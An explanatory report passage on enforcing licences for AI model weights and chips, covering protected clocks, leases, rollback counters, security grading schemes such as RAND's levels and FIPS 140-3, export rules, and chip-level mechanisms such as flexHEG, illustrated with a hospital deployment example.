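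Companies sell models with expiry dates for offline machines. Microsoft lets customers run some of its AI services without a network connection after they download a licence file. The file also decrypts parts of the software (Microsoft), so a customer cannot simply delete it. A trial licence lasts one month and can be renewed twice (Microsoft). But an offline machine can get the date only from equipment the customer controls. This protection is probably enough for a speech model and a customer acting in good faith, but a developer that expects a determined attack needs something stronger.

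### Protected clocks and signed time

One remedy is a clock that the machine's owner cannot change. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, include a reliable real-time clock among the requirements for enforcing time limits on AI chips. Recent server processors provide part of this. Bettinger and colleagues explain that Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, which protect whole virtual machines, also protect their elapsed-time counters from the software that manages the virtual machines. These counters measure how long a virtual machine has been running, but it still has to get the date from somewhere else.

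A separate security chip with its own clock could supply the date. But the owner of a common type, the Trusted Platform Module, can set its clock to run up to 32.5% too fast or too slow. At the slowest setting, a 24-hour permission would last more than 35 hours. Physical attacks are also possible, and Nasrullah and Anwar describe how a laser aimed at a quartz crystal can change its frequency without leaving any digital trace.

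The machine could instead ask a trusted server for the time. It sends a random number, and the server returns a signed message containing the time and that number, so the hospital cannot forge the reply or reuse an old one. The hospital can still delay the reply, and one that arrives three hours late makes the machine's clock three hours slow. Delay therefore helps a cheat here, although it usually hurts one in a location check by making the machine look farther away.

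The machine can limit this error if it has a stopwatch that the hospital cannot tamper with. Suppose the server signs the time *T*, and the stopwatch shows that the whole exchange took *r* seconds. When the reply arrives, the true time is between *T* and *T* + *r*. If *r* is 0.2 seconds, a clock set to *T* is at most 0.2 seconds slow. The machine can also reject any reply that takes longer than, say, ten seconds. If the hospital controls the stopwatch as well, it can hide a delay of any length.

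T3E, a system designed to work without a protected stopwatch, reads the time from a Trusted Platform Module and limits how many times each reading can be used. If the operator holds back new readings, the program stalls when it reaches the limit. The limit is hard to choose, because a low one stalls honest users and a high one lets a cheat run for a long time on an old reading.

Another system, Triad, connects several protected machines that check their clocks against one another and sometimes against a time server. Bettinger and colleagues built a public version and attacked it. They could slow down or speed up a machine's clock by delaying some of the messages that the machine used to set the clock's speed. The machines were also not allowed to set their clocks back, so each one adopted any later time it received from another. A single machine with a fast clock could therefore push the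 clocks of uncompromised machines far ahead. If a model's licence relied on these clocks, one compromised server could make the model expire early on all the others.

Ordinary clock drift matters much less. Without an attack, the clocks in most of these tests gained or lost roughly 110 microseconds per second, or about 10 seconds a day. Over the seven weeks between the hospital's first key and the end of its licence, that adds up to about eight minutes.

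### Restored backups and counters

As a simpler defence, the program can save the latest date the clock has shown and refuse to run if the clock later shows an earlier one. This prevents the hospital from extending the licence by setting the clock back, but not by stopping the clock whenever the machine is off. If the ward used the model for eight hours a day and the clock counted only those hours, a 30-day licence would last 90 days.

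The saved date is also on a disk that the hospital can restore from a backup. *Rollbaccine* (Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) explains that protected environments secure a program's memory but not its disk. Encryption stops the owner from reading or editing the saved record, but the owner can still replace it with an older copy, which is also genuine. The paper gives the example of a program that blocks an account after ten wrong passwords. An attacker who keeps crashing the program and restoring the old disk can guess forever, because after a restart the program cannot distinguish a restored disk from the result of an ordinary crash.

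The usual remedy is a monotonic counter, a number in hardware that can only increase. The program raises it whenever it saves a record and stores the new value in the record. If the hospital restores an old record, the value in it will be lower than the counter's, and the program can refuse to start. *CRISP* (2024), a design for protecting stored data, reports that the counters in SGX proved impractical and that those in Trusted Platform Modules are slow and wear out quickly. Some ordinary memory chips contain a more durable counter.

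A counter is most useful for limiting total use. Suppose the hospital has paid for 100,000 summaries. To reduce wear on the counter, the program could raise it once per hundred summaries, or 1,000 times in all. It should raise the counter before producing each hundred, because otherwise someone could get uncounted summaries by repeatedly crashing the program just before it recorded them. Counting in advance means that an honest hospital would lose up to a hundred summaries in every crash.

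Copying is a harder problem. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) describes attacks in which two identical copies of a protected program run on different inputs and their states diverge. If the hospital had used 60,000 summaries and then cloned the program, each copy might allow another 40,000. A hardware counter shared by both copies would prevent this, but commercial protected environments rarely offer one. A counter on only one machine also causes problems for honest users, because it stays behind when they move the program. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025) proposes transferring the counter's value with the program and ending the program if the new machine does not load that value correctly. This does not help if the old machine has already failed. Some proposals put a usage meter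 in the AI chip.

Detecting a restored disk also doesn't recover the missing data, so, as Chu and colleagues point out, detection alone turns the attack into a denial of service. Their system copies changes to other machines so the program can recover its latest state, and it slowed most of their tests by no more than 19%. The hospital could restore all its own machines together, so at least one copy would probably have to be elsewhere. It may then be simpler to have an outside server keep the count and grant permission for 1,000 summaries at a time. If someone cloned the program, each clone would gain at most the unused part of the current thousand.

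### Renewing permission from outside

A lease also avoids most of the difficulty with dates. The key service checks the date before renewing, so the hospital's machine only has to measure the time since the last renewal. TDX and SEV-SNP already provide a protected timer for this. If the program keeps the model's key only in memory, a restart erases it and the machine has to request it again, so restoring an old copy of the disk does not recover the key.

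The key service must also shorten the last lease. A renewal at 07:00 on 31 December should last 17 hours instead of 24, or the hospital could run the model until 07:00 on 1 January.

The hospital could block a developer's message telling the machine to stop, just as a chip's owner could block an order to the chip. It can't get around a lease by cutting the network cable, because the machine stops unless it receives a signed renewal. A stop message is still worth sending, since an honest customer will let it through and it can take effect within seconds.

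### Choosing the length of a lease

A short lease lets the developer withdraw permission quickly, but it makes the hospital more vulnerable to network failures, because the machine stops when the lease expires whether the key service rejected the renewal or could not be reached.

Suppose each lease lasts 24 hours and the machine renews it every 12. A renewal at 19:00 on Monday lets the model run until 19:00 on Tuesday. If the developer decides at 19:05 on Monday to refuse further renewals, the model runs for almost 24 more hours. If the developer decides at 06:55 on Tuesday, just before the next renewal, it runs for just over 12. If the network failed at either time instead, the ward could keep using the model for just as long.

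If a lease lasts *L* hours and the machine renews it every *R* hours, the time left is between *L* − *R* and *L* hours.

| Length of lease | Renewal | Delay before a refusal takes effect, and outage the service survives | Renewals per server per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Every 30 minutes | 30–60 minutes | 17,520 |
| 24 hours | Only when it runs out | 0–24 hours | 365 |
| 24 hours | Every 12 hours | 12–24 hours | 730 |
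| 24 hours | Every hour | 23–24 hours | 8,760 |
| 7 days | Every day | 6–7 days | 365 |

The hospital's sample policy renews the lease only when it runs out, so even a brief network fault at 07:00 could stop the model immediately. Renewing every hour would ensure that at least 23 hours remained on the lease when a fault began, without lengthening the developer's maximum wait. The extra requests use few resources, so there is little reason to renew less often.

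These figures assume that the server keeps running. If a power cut takes down the server and the network together, the key is lost from memory, and the ward cannot restart the model even if 20 hours of its lease remain. Saving the key on the protected machine's disk would solve this, but the machine would need a trustworthy date to check whether the saved lease was still valid, so a backup power supply is probably better.

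The two parties can also arrange a backup way to deliver renewals, so that a network failure alone does not stop the model from running. A signed renewal is a tiny file, so a technician could download it on a mobile phone and carry it to the server on a memory stick. The developer could still refuse to issue one. For AI chips, Petrie and colleagues suggest letting a device whose licence has lapsed fall back to a basic set of permitted functions. The hospital could similarly keep a smaller open-weight model for emergencies.

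### Expiry after someone has copied the weights

A lease can limit how long the approved software runs, but it is too slow to prevent theft of the weights. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. If someone found a way to extract the decrypted weights, they could copy them over an ordinary one-gigabit-per-second connection in about 19 minutes, but refusing to renew a one-hour lease takes 30 to 60 minutes to stop a machine.

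A leaked copy of the weights would keep working after the expiry date, because the key service and the approved software enforce that date and nothing in the weights does. The developer might discover which machine had leaked the copy, but *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* notes that this requires a different hidden mark in each machine's copy.

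## Grading hardware by its security

The hospital's licence also requires hardware of a stated security level. Because no machine is secure against everybody, a security level describes the strongest attacker a machine should resist, in terms of skill, money, time and access. An encrypted laptop, for example, protects a file from a stranger who finds it on a train, but not from a colleague who knows the password. The claim that a server is "secure" is too vague to test, but a tester can at least try to disprove a specific claim, such as that a contractor with an administrator's password and one night alone in the server room couldn't copy the weights.

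Whether such a claim is true depends on the chip, the software version, the building and the staff, which can change independently. The chip's design is fixed at manufacture, but the software changes with every update. The building and staff determine who can physically reach the machine. Attestation covers only the chip and its software, so someone has to visit the site to check the building and staff.

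### Two machines that don't fit on one ladder

Suppose the hospital owns two servers. The basement server has a new GPU in confidential mode with the latest firmware, but contractors walk past it every day. The vault server has an older GPU without a confidential mode, but it stands in a guarded room with no outside network connection, and nobody may enter alone. An assessor grades each from 1 (weak) to 3 (strong).

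| | Basement server | Vault server |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | 3 | 1 |
| Software version | 3 | 2 |
| Building | 1 | 3 |
| Staff | 1 | 3 |
| Two administrators working together | Resists, because the weights stay hidden from them | Fails, because they can read the weights in memory |
| An intruder with laboratory tools and a night alone | Fails | Resists, because the guards keep the intruder out |

Neither server is better overall. If the licence required an average grade of 2, both would pass, although each fails against an attacker the developer may care about. If the licence were based on each server's lowest grade instead, both would score 1 and the hospital would have nowhere to run the model.

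One machine clearly outranks another only if it is at least as good in every row. The licence should therefore set a minimum for each row, or list the attackers that matter. The hospital would then also know what to fix, and in this case it could move the new server into the vault.

### RAND's five levels

The best-known scale for grading how well model weights are protected comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024). RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights and asked experts which attackers could use each one.

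| Level | Attacker the system should usually stop | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, guarded data centres |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that makes the weights hard to copy, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Confidential computing, hardware limits on output, four layers |
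| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight layers |

RAND's security levels can be ranked because each class of attacker has, by definition, all the abilities of the class below. But RAND warns that extra protection against malicious code does not compensate for weak protection against burglary or bribery. The hospital could not claim SL4 just because its GPUs support confidential computing, which is one of dozens of measures.

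SL2 does not cover attacks by insiders. The hospital's own administrators are insiders from the developer's point of view, so the developer should ask for at least SL3. But RAND wrote mainly for AI companies guarding their own weights, and here many SL3 measures, such as sweeping the premises for unauthorised devices, would fall to the hospital. If the hospital itself wanted to copy the model, it would be responsible for finding the devices it was using to do so.

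The higher levels are also less certain. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the levels above. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND says its lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A licence that gives only the label "SL3" would leave the parties to argue about what the hospital had promised, so it should also list the measures.

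The scale is for files, and research ideas are harder to protect. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* adapts the scale's five levels to these ideas, some of which can leak in a brief conversation.

### The 2026 standard for SL5

In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out what AI companies would have to start building now to reach it by 2028 or 2029. The draft comes from a non-profit task force that includes engineers from the leading AI companies. The draft assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure.

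The main addition is the weight enclave, an isolated group of machines inside a network that already has no outside connections. Only systems that must read the weights belong in it. They run only tested and signed code, and programmers can't experiment there. Each enclave is at a single site and has no direct network link to other enclaves.

Hardware also limits how fast data can leave the enclave. The standard gives no figure, but suppose the limit is 100 kilobits per second. A thief would then need about 130 days to copy the 140-gigabyte model, compared with 19 minutes over an ordinary fast connection. The enclave could still send six 2,000-character summaries a second, because each is only 16,000 bits.

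The network limit works because the weights are much larger than the answers. A patient thief could still copy out a 16-gigabyte model in 15 days, and might do so unnoticed. Some of RAND's experts considered such limits extremely useful, while others said they were ineffective and would seriously obstruct legitimate work. A network limit also doesn't stop someone from walking out with a disk, so the standard has separate rules for buildings and staff.

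The building rules draw on those for the secure rooms of US intelligence agencies. They require shielding against radio leaks and double-doored entrances that admit one person at a time, and they forbid wireless devices. Staff fall into five sensitivity levels. Only people at the top level may enter without an escort, and two of them must always be present. The chips must keep their memory closed to the rest of the server, encrypt their links to each other and resist tampering wherever data is unencrypted.

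Current chips do not meet these requirements. Thiergart and colleagues note that NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs depend on the server's main processor to isolate their memory. Chipmakers also exclude physical attacks from their threat models, and nothing in current chips stops an attacker from combining permitted operations to leak the weights.

A hospital could not realistically use a model under these rules. Any machine with a network path to the weights must be in a secure room, so a nurse who wanted a summary from the model would have to leave the ward and go to that room without her phone.

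### What a FIPS 140-3 certificate covers

The SL5 standard requires that traffic between sites be encrypted by devices certified to FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules. These modules are the devices or programs that hold keys and encrypt data. An independent laboratory tests each module, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its Canadian counterpart issue the certificate.

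FIPS 140-3 has four levels. Level 1 requires little physical protection. Level 2 requires seals or coatings that show when someone has opened the module. At Level 3, the module must erase its keys when someone opens the cover. At Level 4, it must also detect penetration from any direction and cope with abnormal voltages and temperatures. The laboratory grades several areas separately, and the lowest grade becomes the overall level.

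This is much easier to write into a contract than one of RAND's levels, because the hospital can look up the certificate. But the certificate covers only one version of the module, within a boundary that the manufacturer defines. In 2010 the German security company SySS showed why the boundary matters when it opened encrypted USB sticks from several well-known brands that had certificates under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2. The encryption was sound, but the program that checked the password ran on the user's computer and sent the stick the same unlocking message whatever the password was.

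The hospital could make a similar mistake by buying a Level 3 device to store the model's key and assuming that the weights were also protected to Level 3. The certificate would cover the key while it was in the device, but not the GPU that used the weights.

### How video licences grade devices

Streaming services have checked the security of hundreds of millions of devices for years. Their two main licensing systems, Google's Widevine and Microsoft's PlayReady, grade a device's security before sending it the keys to decrypt a film.

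| What protects the film | Widevine | PlayReady |
|---|---|---|
| Protected hardware handles both the keys and the decrypted video | L1 | SL3000 |
| Protected hardware handles the keys only | L2 | No separate level |
| Ordinary software, made hard to study | L3 | SL2000 |
| Nothing; for testing only | No separate level | SL150 |

The service encrypts each resolution of a film with a different key. When a phone requests the film, it proves its grade with a secret the manufacturer installed, and the licence server sends only the keys allowed for that grade. L3 phones typically get standard definition, and L1 phones get high definition or better.

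OnePlus sold its 5 and 5T phones with only L3, so their owners could not watch Netflix in high definition. In 2018 the company offered to upgrade the phones, but owners had to send them in because a technician had to physically connect each one. This kind of upgrade would be harder for a hospital that had to send in its servers.

The software level, L3, has failed repeatedly. In January 2019 the security researcher David Buchanan announced that he had broken it after a few evenings' work. Patat, Sabt and Fouque (2022), in *WideLeak*, found that several popular Android streaming apps using Widevine still served films to a Nexus 5, which had stopped receiving security updates years earlier. The researchers recovered unprotected films from the phone, but only at resolutions up to 540 lines, the limit for its security grade.

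The grades therefore limited what the flaw exposed, but the services had not cut off phones they knew were out of date. They had a commercial reason not to, since the owners of old phones are still paying subscribers. The higher grades haven't prevented leaks either, as high-definition copies of popular series are easy to find on pirate sites. One successful thief can supply everyone else, and the same is true of model weights.

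A developer could still copy the idea of giving less secure devices something less valuable. The hospital's ward computers might receive a small model that summarises letters, while only the server in the vault receives the large one. If someone broke into a ward computer, the developer would lose only the small model. This wouldn't work if the developer sent the large model to every machine and set the less secure ones to use less of it.

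### The AI Diffusion Framework

The US government tried to make the security of data centres a condition for exporting model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued in the last days of the Biden administration, controlled the export of unpublished weights for models trained with 10^26 or more operations. It exempted models less capable than the best open-weight model, because nobody would have reason to steal them.

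The framework divided the world into three groups of countries, and treated a recipient according to its headquarters as well as its location.

| Recipient's headquarters or ultimate parent | Rule for receiving controlled weights |
|---|---|
| The United States or 18 listed partners, such as Denmark, Japan and the UK | No individual licence needed, even for storage in most other countries, if the recipient met set security conditions |
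| Most other countries, such as Brazil and Poland | A licence, which the government would normally refuse for storage outside the listed countries |
| Countries under a US arms embargo, including China, or Macau | A licence, which the government would normally refuse |

A Danish company could therefore have stored the weights in a Brazilian data centre if it met the security conditions. A Brazilian company with an identical server in the next room would have needed a licence and should have expected a refusal. The two companies would have been treated differently because the two grades address different risks. Guards and locked cabinets protect weights from outsiders, but they don't stop the company that holds the weights from passing them on.

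The Bureau of Industry and Security said it was strict because thieves can copy weights and send them anywhere, so a single diversion could be irreversible. It did not restrict remote use of the models. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the framework and until 15 January 2026 to meet the security conditions for weights.

Neither date mattered, because on 13 May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the framework and not enforce it in the meantime. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* observed that the department had not specifically addressed the weights control. A year later GAO, the auditing office of Congress, found that the announcement had only begun the rescission and that the framework was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. Exporters therefore had to decide how seriously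 to take a regulation that the government had said it would not enforce. According to the law firm Pillsbury, GAO also decided that the blanket refusal to enforce the framework was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress.

On 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the framework's regulations, including the weights control, and noted that nobody had ever enforced them. Its new restrictions on chips and remote access don't replace the security conditions for storing weights.

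No general US export rule now sets security requirements for the buildings that hold advanced models' weights. The government can still require a licence for a particular model, as it did for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, and the older restrictions on dangerous users and uses remain. Otherwise, the developer decides what security to require. The framework's conditions never took effect, so there is no evidence of whether they would have prevented a theft.

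### When an approved machine turns out to have a flaw

A grade reflects what people knew about the hardware's security when they assigned it. Suppose that on 3 December researchers publish a flaw in version 9 of the GPU firmware, which the hospital's servers run and the developer's policy accepts. The servers now resist fewer attackers, even though nothing on them has changed.

The chipmaker usually knows most about the flaw and can publish a lower status for the affected version. Intel, for example, issues signed lists that mark versions of its protected environments as up to date, out of date or revoked. The developer then decides whether the key service will still accept an out-of-date version. If the service stops accepting such a version at 10:00 on Thursday, and servers hold 24-hour leases that they renew every hour, the last affected server stops by 10:00 on Friday.

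The hospital may need longer than that to recover. It has to wait for version 10, test it and restart each server, and the developer may have to approve a new software image. If this takes until Tuesday, the ward loses the model for four days because of a flaw that perhaps nobody has exploited.

Estonia faced this problem on a national scale in 2017. *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues) showed that a widely used security chip generated weak keys, despite passing demanding certifications. About 760,000 Estonian identity cards contained the chip, and doctors used theirs to sign prescriptions. The researchers warned the authorities on 30 August. The government kept the cards working while it prepared a remote update, then suspended the old certificates on 3 November, 65 days after the warning. It gave medical staff priority in renewing their certificates.

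Waiting was a gamble, but a reasonable one, since breaking a single key would have cost tens of thousands of dollars in computing. Model weights may justify less patience, because a thief needs to succeed only once. The deadline should depend on how hard the flaw is to exploit, and the parties should agree on it before they need it. The hospital's contract might say:

| Newly found flaw | Time until the key service refuses the old version | What the hospital does meanwhile |
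|---|---|---|
| Someone is already using it to steal weights | None | Switches to a smaller open-weight model |
| An attacker can use it over the network | 3 days | Blocks all but essential connections |
| An administrator can use it | 14 days | Requires two people for every login |
| An attacker needs laboratory tools and hours with the chip | 90 days | Locks the room and records every visit |

The temporary measures must block the particular attack. A locked room helps against someone who needs to open the server, unless they have the key, but it does not help against a flaw that attackers can exploit over the network.

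Certification can make it harder to fix a flaw. A FIPS 140-3 certificate applies to the tested version, so the hospital might have to choose between a certified version with a known flaw and a corrected version that no laboratory has tested. NIST revokes the certificates of unacceptable modules but marks those of old ones as historical, which lets government agencies keep using existing equipment after weighing the risk. The contract could make the same distinction, and should let the hospital install an urgent fix before recertification.

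Petrie and colleagues suggest compulsory firmware updates every three months, but these would help only partly. A server could keep running the flawed version for almost three months after a fix came out, unless the rule-setters shortened the interval in an emergency. Updates also help only if a fix exists. If the flaw is in the chip's circuits, the hospital may need new servers, which could take months to arrive.

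The contract should therefore say who pays for them. A developer would have a reason to lower grades too readily if it also sells hardware or wants to move the hospital to a more expensive plan, and a reason to do nothing if it fears losing the customer, like the streaming services with their old phones. An outside laboratory could decide how serious a flaw is, and the developer could keep the right to stop everything for a few days if it has evidence of a theft.

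The hospital can also avoid depending on one type of chip. The SL5 standard requires two encryption devices from different suppliers at each connection between sites, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. If the hospital bought half its servers with one maker's processors and GPUs and half with another's, a newly found flaw would probably stop only half of them. The ward would still get its summaries, but more slowly until the stopped servers were running again. The hospital would also have to maintain two approved software images.

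## Licences enforced by the chip itself

Withholding a model's key restricts only that model. If the hospital's licence ends on 31 December, its servers can still run anything else on 1 January, including a newly downloaded open-weight model. An operating licence restricts the chip, whatever model it is running. Without a valid licence, the chip blocks some or all work.

The two kinds of lock cover different cases.

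| | Chip whose operating licence has lapsed | Chip with no such mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's encrypted model, without its key | Does not run | Does not run |
| An open-weight model | Does not run | Runs |
| A stolen, decrypted copy of the developer's model | Does not run | Runs |

The developer gains little from the chip lock, because a thief would use other chips. A government worried about smuggled chips or dangerous open-weight models gains more, since nobody can withhold the key to weights that are already public. The hospital is worse off, because a lapsed operating licence would also stop any small open-weight model it kept for emergencies.

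### A licence delivered as firmware

James Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) sets out the simplest detailed design. The design needs no new hardware, so a chipmaker could use a firmware update to add it to chips it has already sold.

A regulator would issue each licence as a small signed file with three entries: the chip it is for, a serial number, and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. Petrie's example allows 10^15 cycles. This allowance lasts just under six days at two billion cycles a second, roughly the speed of a modern AI chip.

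Once the chip has started up and checked its firmware, it does the following:

1. It searches its permanent memory for a licence. It accepts one only if the file names this chip, has a higher serial number than any licence used before, grants a sensible allowance and has the regulator's signature.
2. If it finds none, it reports an error and refuses all computation.
3. If it finds one, it records the serial number as used, adds the allowance to a meter and works normally.
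4. It counts the meter down as it runs. At zero it halts and returns to step 1.

The licence file contains the chip's identity, so that an owner cannot use the licence on other chips, and a serial number, so that they cannot reuse it on the same chip.

Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they closely track how long a chip is in use. The chip therefore doesn't need a trusted clock, but the licence can't expire on a set date. An owner could also save up licences and use them after the regulator stopped issuing new ones. To discourage this, the regulator could require an attestation that the chip had used its old licences before it issued more.

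The design needs three security features, each of which blocks a way round the licence:

- Firmware verification makes the chip reject firmware without its maker's signature. Otherwise the owner could install a version with no licence check.
- Rollback protection stores the oldest firmware version the chip may run, in a counter that only goes up. Otherwise the owner could reinstall last year's firmware, which has a genuine signature but no licence check.
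- Secure permanent memory keeps the record of used licences. If the owner could restore an older record, a spent licence would work again.

NVIDIA's public documentation suggests that its H100 has all three, but does not give the amount of free secure memory. Petrie guesses that tens or hundreds of bits are free, and the chip can write each one only once. If 100 bits are free and each licence uses one, a chip that stays in service for five years can accept a new licence about every 18 days. The chip loses the rest of its allowance whenever it is switched off, so it needs a new licence after each restart. A hospital that restarted its servers every week would use up all 100 bits in under two years.

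The chip could instead send the regulator a request containing a random number each time it starts, and accept only a reply whose signature covers that number. It would then have no record to protect, but the hospital would need a new reply after every power cut.

### What the firmware design left exposed

The firmware design doesn't protect against physical attacks on the chip. Petrie and Aarne describe the most common kind, in which an attacker disturbs the chip's voltage while it checks a signature, so that it accepts unapproved firmware. An attacker might also tamper with the meter, or with the circuit that halts the chip. Petrie argues that such attacks might need expensive equipment and would be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. This would reassure a regulator worried about large data centres more than one worried about a thief who wants only one server.

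A mistake in the firmware could be much cheaper to exploit. The chip accepts any signed version that its rollback counter allows, so one faulty release could permanently unlock every chip whose counter had not yet advanced past it. NVIDIA made a similar mistake with a simpler lock in 2021. It limited how fast some of its gaming chips could mine cryptocurrency, and within weeks it accidentally published a test driver that removed the limit from one model.

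The signing keys are another weak point. Someone who stole the regulator's key could issue unlimited licences, and someone with the chipmaker's key could approve firmware that doesn't require one. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a model of how groups could govern AI agents, treats whoever holds the licence-signing key as the real governing authority. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, for example two-thirds of an approved group. Chipmakers could deliver the licences but should probably not decide who gets them, because they have a commercial interest in the decision.

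Petrie expected a proof of concept to take about three months and thought deployment might be possible within a year. More than two years later, no chipmaker appears to have released such firmware.

Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes defending against physical attacks by putting thousands of small locks on each chip. Each lock controls an essential function, such as adding numbers or routing data. The lock starts with an allowance of zero, generates its own random number, and enables the function only after receiving a licence signed for that number. An attacker would have to disable most of the locks without damaging the circuits around them. The locks contain only public keys, so there is no secret to steal from the chip.

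Each lock needs about 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand locks would need 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. The locks have to be put in the chip when the factory makes it, and so far they have only been designed, not built. Anyone who destroyed every copy of the signing key would permanently disable all the chips, so Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places.

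### Intel On Demand

Some commercial processors already use licences to control what the hardware does. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Intel On Demand, which requires customers to buy a licence to unlock certain chip functions.

Intel's customers have much less reason to attack the lock than a smuggler with a locked AI chip would. Intel's processor does its ordinary work without a licence, so a customer who broke the lock would gain only functions that were already for sale, while the smuggler would gain the use of the whole chip. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from a Washington think tank, warns that commercial mechanisms are not usually designed to resist a well-funded attacker who has the hardware.

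RAND proposed a harsher version for AI chips, which would cut a GPU to 1% of its normal performance once its licence expired. At that speed, a summary that normally takes 30 seconds would take 50 minutes. A technician could still test a repair, but the ward couldn't use the model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes the similarity between RAND's proposal and Intel's product.

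### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is a design for a chip that can enforce detailed rules about the work it does, which gives finer control than a licence that only turns the chip on or off. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) required that bypassing the mechanism, even by sophisticated tampering, should leave the device permanently unusable, and that the people in charge should be able to change the rules without changing the hardware. Petrie and colleagues developed the idea in 2025 for ARIA, a British government research agency.

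The design adds a second processor, the guarantee processor, between the AI chip and everything else. It can read all the data and instructions going in and out, encrypt what leaves, sign statements about what the chip has done, and block work that breaks a rule. Ansari points out that nobody has yet measured how much this would slow the chip down, and that relying on one guarantee processor creates a single point of failure.

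Both processors sit in a sealed enclosure. A fine wire mesh in its walls could detect a drill, because breaking the mesh changes its electrical properties. A battery would keep the sensors working when the power is off. If the sensors detect tampering, the device erases its secret keys. It could also destroy the chip by blowing many microscopic fuses.

An AI chip is hard to seal because it gets so hot. NVIDIA's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, about as much as a small electric heater, so air or liquid has to pass through the walls of the enclosure. An enclosure that holds several chips is easier to build, but the chance is higher that one of them will fail where nobody can reach it to repair it. Petrie and Aarne think that a state could probably break into today's best enclosures, though they can't say what it would cost per device.

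The rules are software, and the guarantee processor accepts a new version only if enough authorised signatories have signed it. Suppose five governments hold keys and any three can approve a change. No government could then impose a rule alone, and two could be absent without blocking an urgent fix. Major changes might instead need four signatures and small adjustments only two. An update can also change who signs future updates, so the first signatories could give their power away or keep others out.

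An owner who dislikes a new rule could choose not to install it. To prevent this, Petrie and Aarne propose stating a minimum rule version in each operating licence, so that a chip with older rules would stop. This would work even for a chip with no internet connection, because the owner can deliver licences and updates on a memory stick.

FlexHEG devices could also restrict which devices a model can be sent to. The guarantee processor encrypts the weights so that only the receiving device can read them. A rule could forbid sending a powerful model to any device outside an approved list, or to any chip that isn't a flexHEG. A thief would then have no readable copy to run on an ordinary chip, a protection that an operating licence alone does not give the developer. This protection works only if the weights have never been unencrypted elsewhere, for example on the developer's own older machines.

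### The hospital's licence on a flexHEG chip

The hospital could accept the developer's conditions without involving a government. Petrie and colleagues describe binding commitments, rules that an owner places on its own chips and can't remove for a fixed time. With eight flexHEG chips, the arrangement might go like this:

1. In October the hospital commits its chips to three rules for this model. They may run it only while a landmark confirms that they are inside the country, only until 23:59 on 31 December, and only with approved firmware. They must then delete it.
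2. Each chip signs a statement that the rules are in force and that its enclosure is intact.
3. The developer checks the eight statements and encrypts the model for those eight chips.
4. The guarantee processors check the conditions while the model runs.

The commitment should last a few days longer than the licence. If both ended at the same moment, the hospital might be able to lift the rules before the chips had deleted the model.

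The hospital would no longer depend on a key service, but the developer would lose the power to withdraw permission early by refusing to renew a lease. The developer could regain that power by adding a lease to the rules.

A government might separately require an operating licence for the same chips, so the hospital would hold two permissions that could end at different times. The chips could still run other models if only the developer's licence expired. But if the operating licence expired first, the developer's model would normally stop too, even though the hospital had paid for it until the end of the year.

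### Work a chip may always do

Petrie and colleagues propose softening the effect of a lapsed operating licence with a baseline ruleset, which defines the work a chip may do even without a licence. They compare it to a bill of rights for chip owners. The ruleset could cover two kinds of work.

The first is anything done on a small group of chips. A single server with eight GPUs can't train a leading model, and a determined criminal could probably get that much computing power elsewhere. The chips would have to confirm that their outside connection was too slow for them to secretly be part of a larger group.

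The other is work that an authority has approved in advance, such as running a particular model with particular safeguards. If the authority had signed the hospital's small open-weight model, the ward could keep using it even without a valid licence. Petrie and colleagues suggest that, if authorities approved most popular models this way, most chips used for running models might never need an operating licence, and only people developing new models would have to apply for one.

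A promise that nobody can withdraw is risky, however, because an authority might approve a model and learn a year later that it helps people make weapons. Mistakes in the baseline would also be hard to correct, because an owner who benefited from a loophole could decline the update. Petrie and Aarne add that the baseline's level is hard to choose. A generous baseline leaves little to control, and a very low one gives the owner almost nothing.

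### Limiting the power of whoever runs the landmarks

A location rule makes a flexHEG chip enter a restricted mode unless a reply from a landmark shows that the chip is close enough to the landmark. If the landmark's operator can tell which chip sent a request, it can covertly stop a hospital's chips by not replying to their requests, even though they haven't moved.

Petrie and colleagues suggest anonymous checks, in which the chip sends the landmark a message that doesn't identify the chip, times the reply, and calculates the farthest it could be from the landmark. The operator could then stop one hospital only by refusing everyone nearby. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that the operator could still refuse all anonymous messages. The network address on a message might also reveal the sender. Passing messages through a relay would hide the address, but the longer journey would make the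 chip look farther away.

The chips could also accept landmarks run by several states. How much this helps depends on how many landmarks must confirm the location. Suppose three states each run one landmark near the hospital.

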